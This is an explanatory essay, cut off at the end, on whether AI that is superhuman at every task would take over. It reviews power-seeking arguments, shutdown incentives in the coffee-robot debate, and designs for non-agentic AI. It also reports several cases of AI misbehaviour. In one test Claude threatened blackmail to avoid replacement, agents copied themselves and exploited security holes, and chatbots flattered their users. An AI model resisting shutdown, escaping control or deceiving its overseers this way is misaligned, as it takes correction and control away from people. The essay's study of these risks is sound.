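# Why AI that outperforms humans at every task would not necessarily take over: capability, agency and dependence on human infrastructure

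## What the claim says and what a takeover would require

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that would otherwise need human thought, such as proving theorems, writing software or reading X-rays. For decades these systems beat people only at narrow tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, observes that today's models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match a typical person across the full range of tasks. Many accounts of AI catastrophe move directly from machines surpassing people at everything to machines taking control. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what "surpassing people at everything" and "taking control" mean.

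Takeover here means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will, whether or not anyone dies. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. A hospital that lets software schedule its surgeons is far from that point, since the managers can drop the software next week. Loss of control can be active, where AI systems work against human oversight, or passive, where people hand over one decision after another until they no longer have control. People who infer that AI would take over because it outperforms humans usually have the active kind in mind.

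The inference from "AI outperforms humans at every task" to "AI will take over" is invalid if there is even one coherent case in which the first is true and the second is false, and such cases are not hard to describe. A takeover could still be likely enough to worry about, just as foresters rightly worry about dry summers even though a dry summer does not guarantee a forest fire. How likely a takeover is depends on what people build and how they use it.

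### Five requirements

For AI systems to take over by their own action, five things would have to be in place:

1. ability: enough skill at planning, persuasion, engineering and much else to overcome the people and institutions that would resist;
2. agency: the system acts on the world over many steps, with little supervision, to bring about some outcome;
3. a motive: the system pursues some outcome that control over people would serve;
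4. access: its decisions take effect through money, computers, machines or people who follow its advice;
5. staying power: it can keep control afterwards, through breakdowns, shortages and human attempts to recover.

Superiority at every task gives an AI ability but does not guarantee the other requirements. Sienicki and Sienicki draw up a similar list (capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence) and note that a machine that is brilliant at mathematics or programming may still have little effect outside the setting where people use it. Two identical models can pose quite different risks if one runs in an isolated test environment and the other sends messages and operates tools. They also insist that permanence needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that a system could cause severe harm. Their list is not meant as a checklist for every disaster, and neither are the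 five requirements above. A person could do great damage with an obedient system that had no motive, and passive loss of control requires no motive in the machine because people hand over control themselves.

People who expect a takeover rightly point out that the requirements are not independent. A system with the skills of the best fraudster, lobbyist and engineer might earn, steal or talk its way into whatever access it lacked, then build what it needed to keep control. But skill cannot produce a motive to seek control, and outperforming humans at every task does not show that a system has one.

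The more careful arguments for concern do not assume that superior capability leads to takeover. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes creating *agents* much more intelligent than people as "playing with fire", especially if their objectives are problematic, but still uses a six-premise argument to reach catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems that don't outperform humans at everything can also be hard to control when people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

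### Which humans, and which tasks

The idea of AI that outperforms humans at every task is less definite than it sounds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public, defines superintelligence as any intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar and has no settled definition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says AGI is usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

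Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, find no consensus in industry or academia on what "artificial general intelligence" means. They sort the competing definitions by whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the tasks include everything, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

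The opponent changes from one definition to the next as well. Genewein and colleagues place AGI at about the level of the median person. Their artificial superintelligence must reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The difference bears directly on ability. A takeover would be a contest with governments, armies and companies, and a machine that beat each person separately at each task might still lose to all of them together. (Against that, whoever has one such system can run a great many copies of it.)

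Some definitions also assume agency, as OpenAI's does by referring to "highly autonomous systems". Some writers on AI risk go further and start from "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world, the kind of thing that world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen are good at. Resources count towards this standard, so a brilliant AI sealed inside a simulation has no strategic power. An argument for takeover needs far fewer further steps from this premise, because it already includes ability, agency and a fair amount of access. It is also a much stronger premise than "beats humans at every test we can think of", and evidence for the weaker premise does not establish it.

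None of these definitions includes a motive. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) notes that most working definitions of AGI describe capability and leave the system's goals unspecified. This is true even of a definition that assumes agency. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an *agent's* average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. The average covers every computable reward function, meaning every goal that could be written as a program. A high score therefore shows that the agent can pursue whatever goal the examiner sets, but not which goal it would pursue if left alone.

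### Being able and being disposed

A chess engine illustrates the difference between capability and agency. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player of all time. Such a program sits idle until somebody gives it a position, then returns a move and goes idle again.

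AI safety researchers would call the engine's strength a capability, which is what a system can do when someone gives it a task and it tries. A propensity is what a system tends to do. Claims that AI surpasses humans are about capability, but a takeover would also require a propensity to take over.

Some papers do treat a chess engine like this one as having a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes its steady progress towards checkmate, whatever the opponent does, as agency, and adds that this doesn't require supposing the program "wants" to win. Both descriptions are fair within the game. Goal-directedness is how far a system uses its abilities to reach a given outcome, adjusting when obstacles arise, and the engine has plenty of it in chess but none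 outside. It won't stop anyone from pulling the plug, because it considers only chess moves. The agency that matters for takeover is wider and involves acting on the world over many steps with little supervision. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) compares seven leading definitions of agency, all of which include goal-directed behaviour. But asking whether a system has *some* goal is too coarse. One has to ask which outcomes it steers towards, over how long a period, and across how much of the world.

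Sceptics sometimes rely too heavily on the chess example. The engine ignores its power supply partly because it has no representation of power supplies. A system that outperformed people at everything would have an excellent model of electricity, of its operators and of what happens when they switch it off. The chess engine shows that a system can be superhuman at one game without having aims in the wider world, but not that the same would be true of a system that was superhuman at everything.

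The phrase "every task" is ambiguous. If it covers only questions with answers, such as how to prove a theorem, translate a contract or find a tumour in a scan, a system could surpass everybody at all of them and do nothing between questions. Some researchers think this would be enough for general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that today's language models already have it, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their case along with replies from readers, many of them philosophers. Chen and his colleagues hold that intelligence does not require autonomy, and they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when somebody asked. One reader, Will Conner, objected that a generally intelligent system must plausibly be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively, and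 that Chen and his colleagues had hardly argued against this.

Part of that disagreement is about the meaning of a word, and looking at which tasks are included avoids it. Suppose they include running a company for ten years. Answering a question is not enough to do that. The system would have to follow the market, hire and dismiss people, notice in year three that the plan had failed, and make another. If this counts as a task, a system that outperforms humans at every task must be able to act as an agent, so an oracle that only answers questions does not meet the description.

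A system can be able to act as an agent without being disposed to. In a later essay from a series on how to solve the alignment problem, Carlsmith distinguishes being capable of planning from having behaviour that is driven by planning. A language model might be capable of certain forms of planning even if its ordinary output doesn't come from a plan. And a system that ran the company superbly because its owners had told it to might stop when the ten years were up.

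Long tasks do require something closer to agency, though. While it ran the company, the system would be steering towards an outcome, and competitors, regulators or owners who had changed their minds might stand in the way. Whether it then did something its owners never wanted would depend on whether it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers or users did not intend. Without misalignment, its agency would make it a very good manager for the owners.

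### Any goal, or no goal

The usual theory of what such an agent might pursue comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Its best-known part is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, not wisdom or decency. For example, a superintelligent machine might have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that installing a chosen goal in a superintelligence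 could still be hard in practice.

The separability claim is that a system can be highly capable across all tasks without pursuing goals of its own. People often confuse it with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about what goal an agent has. That thesis describes how "possible agents" can vary, so it assumes an agent with a goal.

Neither orthogonality nor separability entails the other. If great capability always brought some goal with it, and that goal could be anything, orthogonality would be true and separability false. If every highly intelligent agent came to love justice, but some highly capable systems were not agents, separability would be true and orthogonality false. Confusing the two does damage because they support opposite sides. Orthogonality gives grounds for worry because a highly intelligent machine need not be kind, while separability gives grounds for calm because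 such a machine need not have goals at all.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses as highly unrealistic the scenario in which an AI turns the whole Earth into paperclips. It argues that intelligence and values are inseparable because an organism learns what it needs to know in order to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is full of values from the beginning. This only partly answers Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which covers all possible agents and not just evolved ones. And if intelligence always comes with values, a supremely capable system with no goals of its own is less plausible, which weakens one of the better arguments made by sceptics of AI takeover.

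The other half of Bostrom's theory is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as survival and resources, because these raise the chances of achieving many goals in many situations.

The claim that agents tend to seek power applies only to agents that already have goals, and even for them it does not by itself show that a takeover would follow. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts that the claim contains at least an element of truth but identifies two further premises in the argument for catastrophe. The first is that developers could not tell with much confidence, before release, that they had trained the tendency out. The second is that a superhuman agent that valued power would be a catastrophic danger to humanity.

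Carlsmith adds that the agent must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code, for example, may have no time to benefit from stolen computers. The agent must also prefer seizing power to its best alternative, after accounting for the chance of failure and anything it dislikes about the methods. Carlsmith expects agency and long-term aims, or something close to them, to arise by default, because companies are trying to build systems that can manage long projects. He finds the argument that incentives would favour going rogue "much less clear", except for a system so far ahead that it could take over the world easily and by many different routes.

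So the inference has two gaps. The first is between capability and goals. Tarsney thinks it "not at all obvious" that a sufficiently capable system must be an agent, but likely that people will choose to build agents anyway. Genewein and colleagues likewise hold that capability and agency are separable in theory, but that economic pressure pushes developers to combine them. The second gap is between goals and lasting power. An agent that sought control would have to win it from people who were trying to stop it, then keep it while humans still ran the power stations, chip factories and repair crews that its computers depend on.

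## Whether a drive for power comes with intelligence

Many people who doubt that a highly intelligent machine would seek power argue that humans want power because of evolution, which machines did not go through. The best-known statement of this view is "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 *Scientific American* essay by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, then at Facebook.

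Zador and LeCun think that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in human history. Our primate ancestors were often violent, and a clever one could rise in the group and have more offspring. But intelligence, they argue, is an adaptation like sharp claws or the ability to fly, and by itself it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Elephants and orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Males of both species fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suspect that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. LeCun repeated in a 2026 interview, reported by ThePrint, that the human desire for domination doesn't come from our intelligence.

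The animals are decent evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive to dominate, but poor evidence that it can exist without a drive to survive. An orangutan with no interest in ruling other orangutans will still flee a fire. The psychologist Steven Pinker has joked that women are the one highly advanced intelligence we know of that evolved without the urge to conquer. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who quotes the joke in an essay for Human Progress, adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone meddle with their life goals. A machine with those traits would be hard to switch off even if it had no wish to rule. Since every intelligent animal evolved, none of them can show us intelligence without a wish to go on living. Zador and LeCun instead rely on the claim that AI systems had no need to develop a survival instinct because they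 did not pass through natural selection.

### What selection acts on

The engineer Eric Drexler defends that claim more carefully in *The Resource Frame* (2026). In nature, selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that dies before breeding passes on no genes, so self-preservation comes before everything else, and every mental ability in animals evolved because it served survival and reproduction.

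AI development also involves selection, but of different things. During training, a program repeatedly measures the error in a model's output and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the error slightly smaller. Researchers then choose among designs, datasets and training methods according to how well the resulting models perform. No one rewards an individual system for lasting longer. Each adjustment builds on the half-trained model instead of eliminating it. Research teams also copy one another's best ideas, whereas bats had to evolve wings separately from birds.

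Much of what an organism must do, including reproducing, repairing itself and acting unprompted, is therefore optional for an AI system. Even identifying "the system" can be hard, since one product may briefly use dozens of models. Drexler proposes that we think of intelligence as a resource for people to shape and direct, rather than as a creature trying to break free. In a note, he points out that rewarding a system for winning a game does not teach it to seek out games to play. *Instrumental succession* (2026) draws a similar contrast between the evolutionary history of humans and the engineered history of AI, and criticizes much speculation about AI for assuming that machines will behave like organisms.

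Drexler claims less than Zador and LeCun do. He accepts that AI systems can come to pursue goals, even survival-oriented ones, through training by reward, imitation of people, designs that keep a goal in place over time, or companies that set AI to maximise profit. He denies that such goals arise by default from making a system more capable. He adds that anyone who says capability itself produces dangerous agents has to show this for *all* sufficiently capable AI, while he only has to show that *some* designs avoid it.

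One such design is enough to show that superiority does not necessarily lead to takeover. But a safe design is little comfort if nobody uses it, and Carlsmith and Tarsney both expect people to build agents.

### Natural selection among AI systems

The claim that AI has not been through natural selection would also lose its force if natural selection were now beginning to act on AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and between countries will cause this. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions do not require DNA. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some far more than others.

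The arithmetic is simple. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copying is faithful, it reads:

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies each individual leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose there are ten AI systems. Five never break the law (*z* = 0) and five break it when they are unlikely to be caught (*z* = 1). If customers take one copy of each law-abiding system and three of each law-breaking one, the next generation has five law-abiding systems and fifteen law-breaking ones, so the law-breaking share rises from a half to three quarters.

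Hendrycks expects AI systems that deceive their overseers or gather influence to outcompete those that don't, because they have more options, just as a company without scruples takes business from one that has them. This selection could act faster than biological selection, which often needs centuries to change a population visibly, because millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

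Hendrycks calls the result "selfish", by which he means any behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, with or without intent. An AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless counts as selfish even if it doesn't know what a human is. Hendrycks says that selfishness in this sense doesn't entail seeking power or preserving oneself, since both can reduce fitness. He also doubts the scenario of an AI obsessed with paperclips, because such an AI would fare badly among rivals without the obsession. His argument would therefore need a further step to show that "selfish" systems want control.

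The equation applies whatever the reason one variant leaves more copies. If customers took three copies of each scrupulous system and one of each sly one, scruples would spread just as fast. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich make this objection in terms of Lewontin's conditions, which breeding satisfies as well as wild nature does. Dog breeders have produced many meek, obedient breeds, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses the broad meaning of natural selection to show that AI is subject to it, then draws conclusions that hold only for *blind* selection, which no one directs. They judge domestication by who controls reproduction, and humans control it for AI, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving offspring.

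Hendrycks anticipated this argument in an appendix to his paper, which calls the distinction between artificial and natural selection unproductive because developers who must keep up with rivals cannot freely choose the traits they want. The two sides therefore disagree about whether competition rewards bad traits. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped to bankrupt Pan Am.

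Aviation is a good precedent for faults that customers can see, such as those that cause crashes, but an AI that quietly misleads a regulator may cost its owner nothing and even make money. Boudry and Friederich concede that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI for lethality just as people have bred dogs for viciousness. They also consider a system clever enough to work out what the breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. They reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to an evolutionary argument, but it doesn't rule out selfish aims arising in training and then staying hidden, a possibility that Boudry and Friederich leave open.

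In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. Boudry welcomed the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) but thought the ecosystem scenario was further off than they did. Müller and colleagues answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders can judge a complicated system only by its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They added that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited security holes to do so without permission. This isn't evolution yet, but it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

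In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry responds that dog breeders also selected for outward traits alone for millennia. He and his critics largely agree about self-copying systems. He supports a ban on releasing them because he too would expect enough rounds of competition in the wild to produce a machine that fights to survive.

### Aims that nobody chose

Breeders don't always get what they select for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence would kill everybody, base their case on this problem in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the book's online supplement. Boudry compares developers to breeders, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to natural selection, because developers keep whatever produces the right behaviour without knowing what is producing it.

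Their example is the squirrel. Squirrels that stored nuts survived more winters, so squirrels now have an urge to hoard. They probably don't know that winter is coming, and studies suggest that they fail to recover more than 70 per cent of what they bury. A squirrel that understood winter and reproduction could have planned its stores, but that would take a far more sophisticated brain, and a blind urge was easier to evolve. Human taste evolved in a similar way. Sweetness was a good sign of nourishment for our ancestors, so we came to like it, and we later invented junk food, which is sweet but not very nourishing.

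Yudkowsky and Soares think training does something similar to AI. Developers may want a model that helps people, but their data often fit "do what makes people say you helped" equally well. They see the result in chatbots that flatter their users, including some who are losing touch with reality. In a much more capable system, they expect a mix of such drives to lead it to pursue strange goals, with human extinction as a side effect.

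This is a serious problem for the claim in Zador and LeCun's essay that, because AI never needed a survival instinct, its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Even without an evolved drive, AI may not end up with the drives its developers intended. But the argument from squirrels doesn't imply a drive for power. A system with an unwanted urge to flatter could be content with its users' approval. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that AI would cause human extinction also depends on a system pursuing its odd aims persistently, across much of the world, and finding people in the way.

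Drexler also predicts that AI systems will flatter people, because he thinks selection in AI development favours whatever pleases us. He worries that such systems could make us dependent and worsen our judgement, as social media feeds already have. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares to a surprising degree about what training rewards, but they disagree about whether it produces habits that people can correct or the beginnings of a will.

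An AI can also pick up human motives more directly. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and humans wrote nearly all of it. People in that text cling to life, scheme for promotion and blackmail their enemies. A model can therefore learn motives that evolved in humans, even though AI itself has not passed through what Zador and LeCun in 2019 called "the crucible of natural selection".

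Drexler calls this the mimicry channel and considers it a real source of trouble. He argues that a pattern learned from text appears only in some contexts and that developers can modify it, whereas an animal's survival drive organises everything else. Boudry's essay for Human Progress applies the same idea to a well-known test in which Claude, Anthropic's model, played an email assistant at a fictional company. Claude discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Boudry thinks the model was continuing a story in which every detail pointed towards blackmail. He still wouldn't give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account, because an agent that is only acting out a deception can do the same damage as one that means it.

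Taking over the world would require sustained effort, so imitating a power-seeking character is a poor basis for it if a model drops the role as soon as the context changes. If developers give an agent one role and leave it running for weeks, however, it may keep up that role long enough to pose a risk. The training text also includes people who keep promises, retire on time and give up control, and a model could imitate them instead.

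### Whether computers want anything

Some sceptics object to describing AI in terms of wants and drives at all. In *Computers Don't Want*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) notes that a computer follows simple instructions. The results can be too complicated for anyone to foresee, and by Rice's theorem no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like. But Fortnow thinks it is a mistake to treat our failure to understand an algorithm as evidence that it has desires. He attributes any goal an AI seems to pursue to its training, and worries more about what people will do with AI.

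Several of Fortnow's readers asked whether a brain does anything more than compute. If it does not, then instructions simple enough for a machine can produce something that has desires, or at least behaves exactly as if it did. Whether an AI takes over depends on its behaviour. A chess engine wants nothing in Fortnow's sense, but it still beats human players. Rice's theorem is not very reassuring either, because a machine that only follows its instructions can do things that nobody who read them foresaw.

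Boudry's version of the objection is more useful because it concerns behaviour. In *What Does AI Want?* he distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are drives that hold in every context and come with a sense of self and an urge to preserve it, from the programmed "goals" of digital systems, which are narrow, context-dependent targets that involve no self. He denies that language models really deceive on similar grounds. A moth with misleading wing patterns knows nothing about deception, but its genes spread when the trick works, whereas a deployed language model gains nothing when somebody believes it.

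This seems right as a description of where goals come from, but it doesn't follow that a goal that didn't evolve must stay narrow. Boudry writes that if you ask AI systems nothing, "they'll just sit there impassively until the end of time", which is true of a bare model but less true of one that software keeps running in a loop. One of his readers replied that chatbots had recently given way to agents that pursue goals for longer and longer periods. Another cited the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents running on OpenAI's models, and argued that a system needs no malice or ego to work against people.

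### The robot that fetches coffee

The most direct reply to Zador and LeCun came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and it does not assume that AI has drives. When LeCun posted their essay on Facebook, Russell answered him in a public argument that a reader later preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to earn reward. A robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch it off first, with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

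If the robot leaves the person alone, the coffee arrives with probability 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, the coffee is certain, so pressing is the best policy whenever *p* is greater than zero. The robot doesn't need hatred, a survival instinct or a lust for power to make this choice. This is instrumental convergence in its simplest form. Human behavior fits the same pattern. Hendrycks notes that most people have no particular desire to harm gorillas, but gorillas are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with ours.

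Zador objected that the button was too convenient. Attacking people is dangerous, because they and their machines would fight back. If an attack carries a probability *q* that someone stops the robot in return, it helps the robot only when *q* is smaller than *p*, which may be rare for a robot that is not all-powerful. An all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell replied that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the things we are trying to avoid. I think the risk Zador describes is a good reason to doubt that killing people would often be the best plan, but Russell also has a point, because a robot that has protected its off switch with a force field is already out of control.

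LeCun's main answer was that people would not be so foolish. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on. Only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or leave no way to add new ones when it misbehaves. Cars without brakes would kill people, he said, so we put brakes in cars. He expected machines to be much easier to correct than humans, whose basic drives we can't rewrite. If all else failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second one solely to defeat it. He also thought that aims adopted as a means are much weaker than built-in ones, or else orangutans would try to dominate too. (An orangutan, though, has few long-range plans that power would help with.)

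Russell replied that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, and gave the example of social media feeds that maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing this several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and later had to remove it. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of noticing a bad side effect and fixing it.

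The Facebook example can't settle the matter, because the feed did nothing to prevent the company from changing it. Russell's robot would have a reason to resist such a change, since with a new objective it might not fetch the coffee. Boudry suggests giving AI systems only conditional, time-limited goals, plus a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. That would remove the incentive in Russell's model. But developers can only penalise the resistance they detect, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training, the system may not learn the rule as intended.

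Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, suggested during the exchange that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. He also worried that as systems grow more powerful, their mistakes will do more harm and leave less time for repair. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, the researcher Alexander Turner found both sides confused. He thought they should have argued about how likely seeking power is to be the best policy, or to be one that a system would learn.

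Boudry and Friederich put instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. Drexler accepts it only for systems that act on final goals rather than merely reason about them. The argument from evolution therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI would inherit a drive for power, but it leaves open whether an AI would seek power as a means to another goal. An AI with no evolutionary history could do so if it had an outcome to bring about and enough work left that being switched off would get in the way.

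## Whether superhuman work can be done without an agent

Russell's coffee robot resists being switched off because it has an outcome to bring about. A system with no such outcome would have no reason to resist, so it matters whether AI could outdo people in every field without being an agent. Researchers call such a system non-agentic AI, or "tool AI" in older texts. It answers, predicts or explains, but does not act to bring about outcomes. How safe people would be depends on whether superhuman AI of this kind is possible, whether it is competitive, meaning about as useful as agents at a similar price, and whether people choose it.

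### Many services instead of one machine

One design is comprehensive AI services, which Drexler (2018) describes in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He started from existing AI systems that transcribed speech, recognised faces or played Go, each doing its job in a limited time with limited resources. He calls such a job a service. AI research consists largely of fairly narrow technical jobs, and by 2018 AI systems were already better than people at some of them, such as designing neural networks. As developers automate more of this work, new services arrive faster, and some of them help to build the next ones. Eventually the services together cover every task that people can do, including making new services. If a hospital needs something that no existing service can do, a development service builds one that can.

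Such a collection would outperform humans at everything, although no single part would have to, and no part would need a goal for the world as a whole. The collection would also speed up its own improvement, but as a stock of technology with no central agent trying to become cleverer.

Drexler thinks people miss this possibility because they confuse learning with competence. We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and a senior surgeon intelligent because of what he can already do. In principle, the surgeon could lose his ability to learn and keep his skill. Drexler also doubted that training one system on everything made sense, since no obvious reward covers organic chemistry, ancient Greek and playing tennis. Language models now learn chemistry and Greek together by predicting text, so his doubt now looks mistaken for those two subjects. The rest of his design is still workable,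 because a company can give a very general model one limited job at a time.

His best example of a superintelligent non-agent is a translator. A system would have to know a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives to translate a chemistry textbook or a Russian novel superbly, but it would still only turn one string of characters into another.

Drexler expects many useful AI services to be agents with limited tasks. He counts a self-driving car as an agent because it plans and acts. He uses war as a hard case. AI might handle tactics at machine speed, while a planning service offers commanders several strategies with different trade-offs between military effect, civilian deaths and international opinion. He expects the commanders to make the choice, because strategy unfolds slowly enough to let them and because they would not want to give up their power. This prediction depends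 on what people will choose. It is plausible for generals and chief executives, who rarely give up power voluntarily, but less convincing where a rival's software decides in seconds.

Combining services also poses a difficulty. Planning, purchasing and monitoring services may each be harmless, but a program that passes the plan to the purchasing service and the results back to the planning service is pursuing an outcome. Drexler's design allows such combinations and relies on people to keep their tasks limited. He acknowledges that somebody could instead let a learning system act freely on the internet to make as much money as possible, with "nasty" results.

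### A system that only predicts

Bengio and his co-authors took a different approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed a single, very general system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. They divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree:

- affordances, the range of actions open to a system (a person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has none);
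- goal-directedness, a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal;
- intelligence, the ability to acquire knowledge and use it.

In their view, an AI needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness together to cause the kind of loss of control they fear. Removing one should therefore be enough, but they keep the intelligence and restrict both affordances and goal-directedness in case one restriction fails.

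Scientist AI has two components. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Each theory receives a weight by Bayes' rule:

weight of theory *T* ∝ 2^(−*L*) × P(data | *T*)

Here *L* is the length of the theory in bits, so simpler theories start with an advantage, and P(data | *T*) is the probability of seeing the data if *T* is true. If two theories fit the data equally well but one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The inference machine answers a question by taking a weighted average of all the theories' predictions. If two equally weighted theories put the chance that a new medicine causes liver damage at 40 per cent and 2 per cent, Scientist AI would answer 21 per cent, whereas a system that had settled on the second theory would confidently call the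 medicine safe.

The system's affordances are restricted because it can only return a probability. Each well-posed question has just one correct probability given the theories and data, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. To prevent goal-directedness, developers train the system on a fixed set of data and never reward it for anything that happens in the world afterwards. It also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it hard to continue a project.

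A predictor can still influence what it predicts. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to forecast the World Cup accurately. The player could predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. One remedy in the 2025 paper is to ask the predictor about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no effect, for instance because somebody deletes it unread.

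LawZero has since turned the proposal into a formal argument. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require that training never select a predictor for the consequences of its answers, a property they call consequence-invariance. They also want developers to label the training data to distinguish "somebody wrote that the Earth is flat" from "the Earth is flat". The predictor then has to explain why people write what they write, including their pleas to stay alive, instead of learning to imitate it. If it works, this would prevent the predictor from picking up human motives from text, as language models do.

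Their main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of some specified harm too far even with a safety filter in place:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of error before training starts. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share by. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

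Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many wrong safety judgements that all fit together. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies and would have to misjudge 100 risky moments for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The errors might not be independent, since a single blind spot about, say, emotional dependence could produce thousands of them at once.

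Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice. Testing could show that *R* is too large but could not certify that it is small. Their paper also sets requirements for labelling the data but doesn't supply a finished method. The case that superhuman non-agentic AI is possible therefore rests on a detailed design and a conditional proof, and no one has yet built the design at that scale. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) fairly describes the safety bet as "architectural", because developers would direct growing capability toward theories and calibrated predictions instead of open-ended agency.

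### Designing a drug both ways

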